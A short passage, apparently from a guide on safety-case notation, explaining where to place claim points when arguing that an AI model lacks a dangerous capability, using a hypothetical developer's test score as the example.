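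Feakins and colleagues say a claim point shows that a *claim* comes with an assertion of confidence, but version 3 of the standard puts claim points on arrows, or on elements that refer to a document or other item. The difference matters when adapting their approach to an inability argument, because confidence in the claim "the model cannot help a non-expert" could come from almost anything, including the developer's general optimism about its model. A claim point on the arrow from the test result to that claim calls for an argument about that step. The invented developer should put a claim point on that arrow and make "any capable model would have scored at least 14" the top goal of the confidence argument.
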